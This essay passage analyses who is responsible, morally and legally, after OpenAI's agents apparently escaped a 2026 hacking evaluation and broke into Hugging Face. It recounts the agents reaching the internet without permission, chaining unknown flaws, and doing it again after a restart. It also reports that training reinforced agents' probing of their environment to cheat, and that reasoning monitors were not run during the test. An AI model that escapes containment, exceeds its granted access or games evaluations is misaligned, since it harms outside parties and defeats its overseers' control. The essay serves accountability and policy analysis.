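
| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
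| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that they needn't stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal software service, and they shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI told the service's maker about a security flaw that the agents had used |
| 7 July | The tests began again |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, through another flaw in the same service |

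OpenAI's best excuse is that it had tested the isolation, and that the agents escaped through flaws it couldn't have repaired because nobody knew about them. This would be a good excuse for the first escape. But by 7 July OpenAI knew that agents in this same test had found one unknown flaw in the service, so it could have foreseen that they might find another. It couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, but that doesn't settle whether it was careless. The same was true of the lift's maker, who couldn't predict which passenger would be stranded.

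A second excuse is ignorance. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. But a team had seen the board in May, and the 27 June responders had connected it with the test. Ignorance may be a decent excuse for a leader whom nobody had told, but it is a much weaker one for the company, which was responsible for getting such warnings to people who could act on them. OpenAI's staff apparently had the important facts but didn't put them together, unlike Volkswagen's staff, who knew about the cheating and hid it.

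OpenAI also controlled the conditions of the test. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters it uses for customers, because a test of what a model can do is of little use if the model refuses to try. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents without changing their scores. It has software that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of trouble, but it didn't run that software on this test. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident using what it had learned, but the agents were writing openly about attacking a third party.

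Training may also have contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. This resembles the imagined engine software that learned to pass emissions tests because its score depended on passing. OpenAI says it is now making wider use of scores that also depend on how an agent completes a task and that reward it for stopping when a task is impossible.

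Königs argued that a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone took due care. OpenAI's account makes it hard to believe that everyone did, but that doesn't tell us who deserves blame, or how much. Blame tends to fall on the people closest to an incident, and the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June are the easiest to identify. But other people decided which tests to monitor and when to restart them.

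### Who hacked Hugging Face, grammatically

OpenAI (2026), the company's first disclosure, attributes nearly all the harmful actions to the models, which "identified and chained vulnerabilities" and were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It also describes human decisions, but mostly without saying who made them. The models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and safeguards "were intentionally not enabled". One sentence does say that "we" run this test without the usual filters, but it presents this as OpenAI's normal practice and doesn't mention who decided on it.

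OpenAI was more forthcoming in its account of 26 August. It still described "dangerous actions that no human directed", but it also said "we did not extend" the usual safeguards to all internal tests and "we restarted" the evaluations. The technical report published the same day describes the restart without naming who did it: "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7."

News outlets mostly followed the first pattern. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) describes the models as hacking Hugging Face, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that they "broke free of their constraints". The programmer Simon Willison came closer to attributing the hack to the company, writing that OpenAI "confesses that it was their agent harness that did this". A harness is the software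 that turns a model into an agent.

It is accurate to say that the agents attacked Hugging Face, but this leaves out the human decisions that matter for blame. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would be worse, because it suggests that someone at OpenAI meant to. It would be fairer to say that OpenAI restarted a hacking test without its usual monitoring, and the agents it was testing broke into another company. The experiments on blame give little reason to think that the usual wording makes readers excuse OpenAI, though it does make the human decisions harder to find. The phrase "no human directed" is also true, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, which can cause harm that nobody directed.

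OpenAI accepted considerable responsibility in practice. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its weak response to early warnings had contributed. It restricted access to the research model, delayed some training and changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Neither post contains an apology or an offer of compensation, and saying that the incident should not have happened is not the same as admitting legal liability.

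OpenAI has given a fairly detailed explanation, which matters if responsibility includes answerability, but outsiders have checked only part of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, a period that includes the attack but neither the warning in May nor the decision of 27 June. As its title indicates, the investigation was about the agents' behaviour rather than the company's. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening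 than its findings. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded.

### Who would have to pay

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of repairing its systems, the obvious claim would be negligence, and the main question would be whether OpenAI had fallen short of what a careful developer would have done. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI fits traditional liability law better than people usually assume. This incident supports his argument, because a court could examine why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July without deciding whether an agent has a mind.

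Negligence law would help less if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if such care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Even a careless company may be hard to sue because, as the think tank interface points out, the unpredictability of agents makes it difficult to show that a harm was preventable. Hugging Face could show this only because OpenAI published what its staff had seen. Srinivasan (2026) therefore wants legislators to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that make an agent's actions traceable.

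A different claim would treat the agents like employees. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well in a company exercise, OpenAI might well be liable even if its managers had been careful. But this claim requires the law to recognise the wrongdoer as a person. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, a leading authority on American agency law, who regards such an AI as "an instrumentality" and not the legal agent of its developer or user. Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) summarises a similar argument, that "AI agent" is a technological label and that software can't accept duties or bear responsibility.

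Treating an AI agent as a mere tool rightly stops a company from passing its liability to software. But it can make the victim's task harder, because a company is automatically liable for certain wrongs by an employee but not for the same behaviour by a tool. The victim has to prove that the company itself was careless, or find a rule of strict liability. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the idea that it is a "mere tool", but they would still make people or companies liable in the end (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026).

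Courts can sometimes avoid the problem by treating what an AI does as the company's own conduct, much as the tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries because they are "above all an expression of Google's business activities". A court could easily extend that reasoning to treat an attack by agents in OpenAI's own test as OpenAI's act. The result might be different when a customer is involved. *The Perp Walk* (Neely, 2026) describes an American appeals court ruling that treated the customer using Perplexity's shopping agent, not Perplexity, as the party entering Amazon's site. The ruling concerned one kind of claim at an early stage of the case, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent does something its customer never wanted.

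Customers who suffer a loss will more often claim against the company that deployed the agent. According to the anonymous guide agentliability-co.pages.dev, the deployer usually pays because the developer normally has no contract with the customer. The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer. Srinivasan notes that the EU's AI Act and California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously both assume such a chain of responsibility, and that the EU Act leaves gaps when an agent does something its designers never considered.

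Product liability gives some victims a direct claim against the maker. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective AI systems. If a family buys a coding agent after that date and a defect makes it wipe their photographs, they must prove the defect and the loss but not that the maker was careless. The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face even if the attack had come later, because it compensates people rather than companies. It also covers only products that someone has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack. Lemkin's records wouldn't have qualified either, because he kept them for business.

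Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would go further and hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as the law already does for damage from dynamite or a pet tiger. A developer that must pay for every escape has a reason to find precautions that no court would have thought to require. It might also have a reason to run fewer of the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. But under Weil's rule developers would also have to pay for damage from untested models they sold, so skipping tests would probably cost them more.

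American politicians haven't settled on an approach. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in the law, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. If these assessments are right, lawsuits won't achieve much unless the law changes. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

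When sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July, they cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger the bill was meant to address. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report serious events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the incident.

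### Pomeranians and wolves

A group at Harvard suggests sorting agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law there, explained the idea by comparing agents to animals in an interview, *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?* (Roden, 2026). If a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but "if a wolf bites you, there’s no one to sue." The interview appeared on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

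Weinstock and his colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain borrow their categories from medieval English law, which dealt differently with pets, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, gives examples of each:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad advice | Fox: a free model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
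| Higher risk | Pit bull: an AI that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human oversight |

Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises a scholarly proposal that treats agents with and without owners differently. An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" that identifies the owner and describes what the agent can do. An agent without an owner could become a kind of company, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open internet. If the insurance is large enough, this avoids the worst problem with electronic persons, which is that they might have nothing to pay with.

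The Hugging Face attack, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf, fits that category badly because the agents ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed what they were doing. They were disobedient but had an owner, like a pit bull that has dug its way under a fence. The framework doesn't separate these two traits, since it calls an agent "domesticated" both if somebody is accountable for it and if it responds to the person using it. Accountability matters for deciding who pays, and SecureWorld's article points out that "it's never done that before" is no excuse for a dog's owner.

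The collar would have been useful for a few days in July, when Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not by whom. The scheme for ownerless agents is less convincing. Its supporters expect these agents to accept incorporation because they would otherwise have no access to the network, but OpenAI's agents also lacked access and found a way in.
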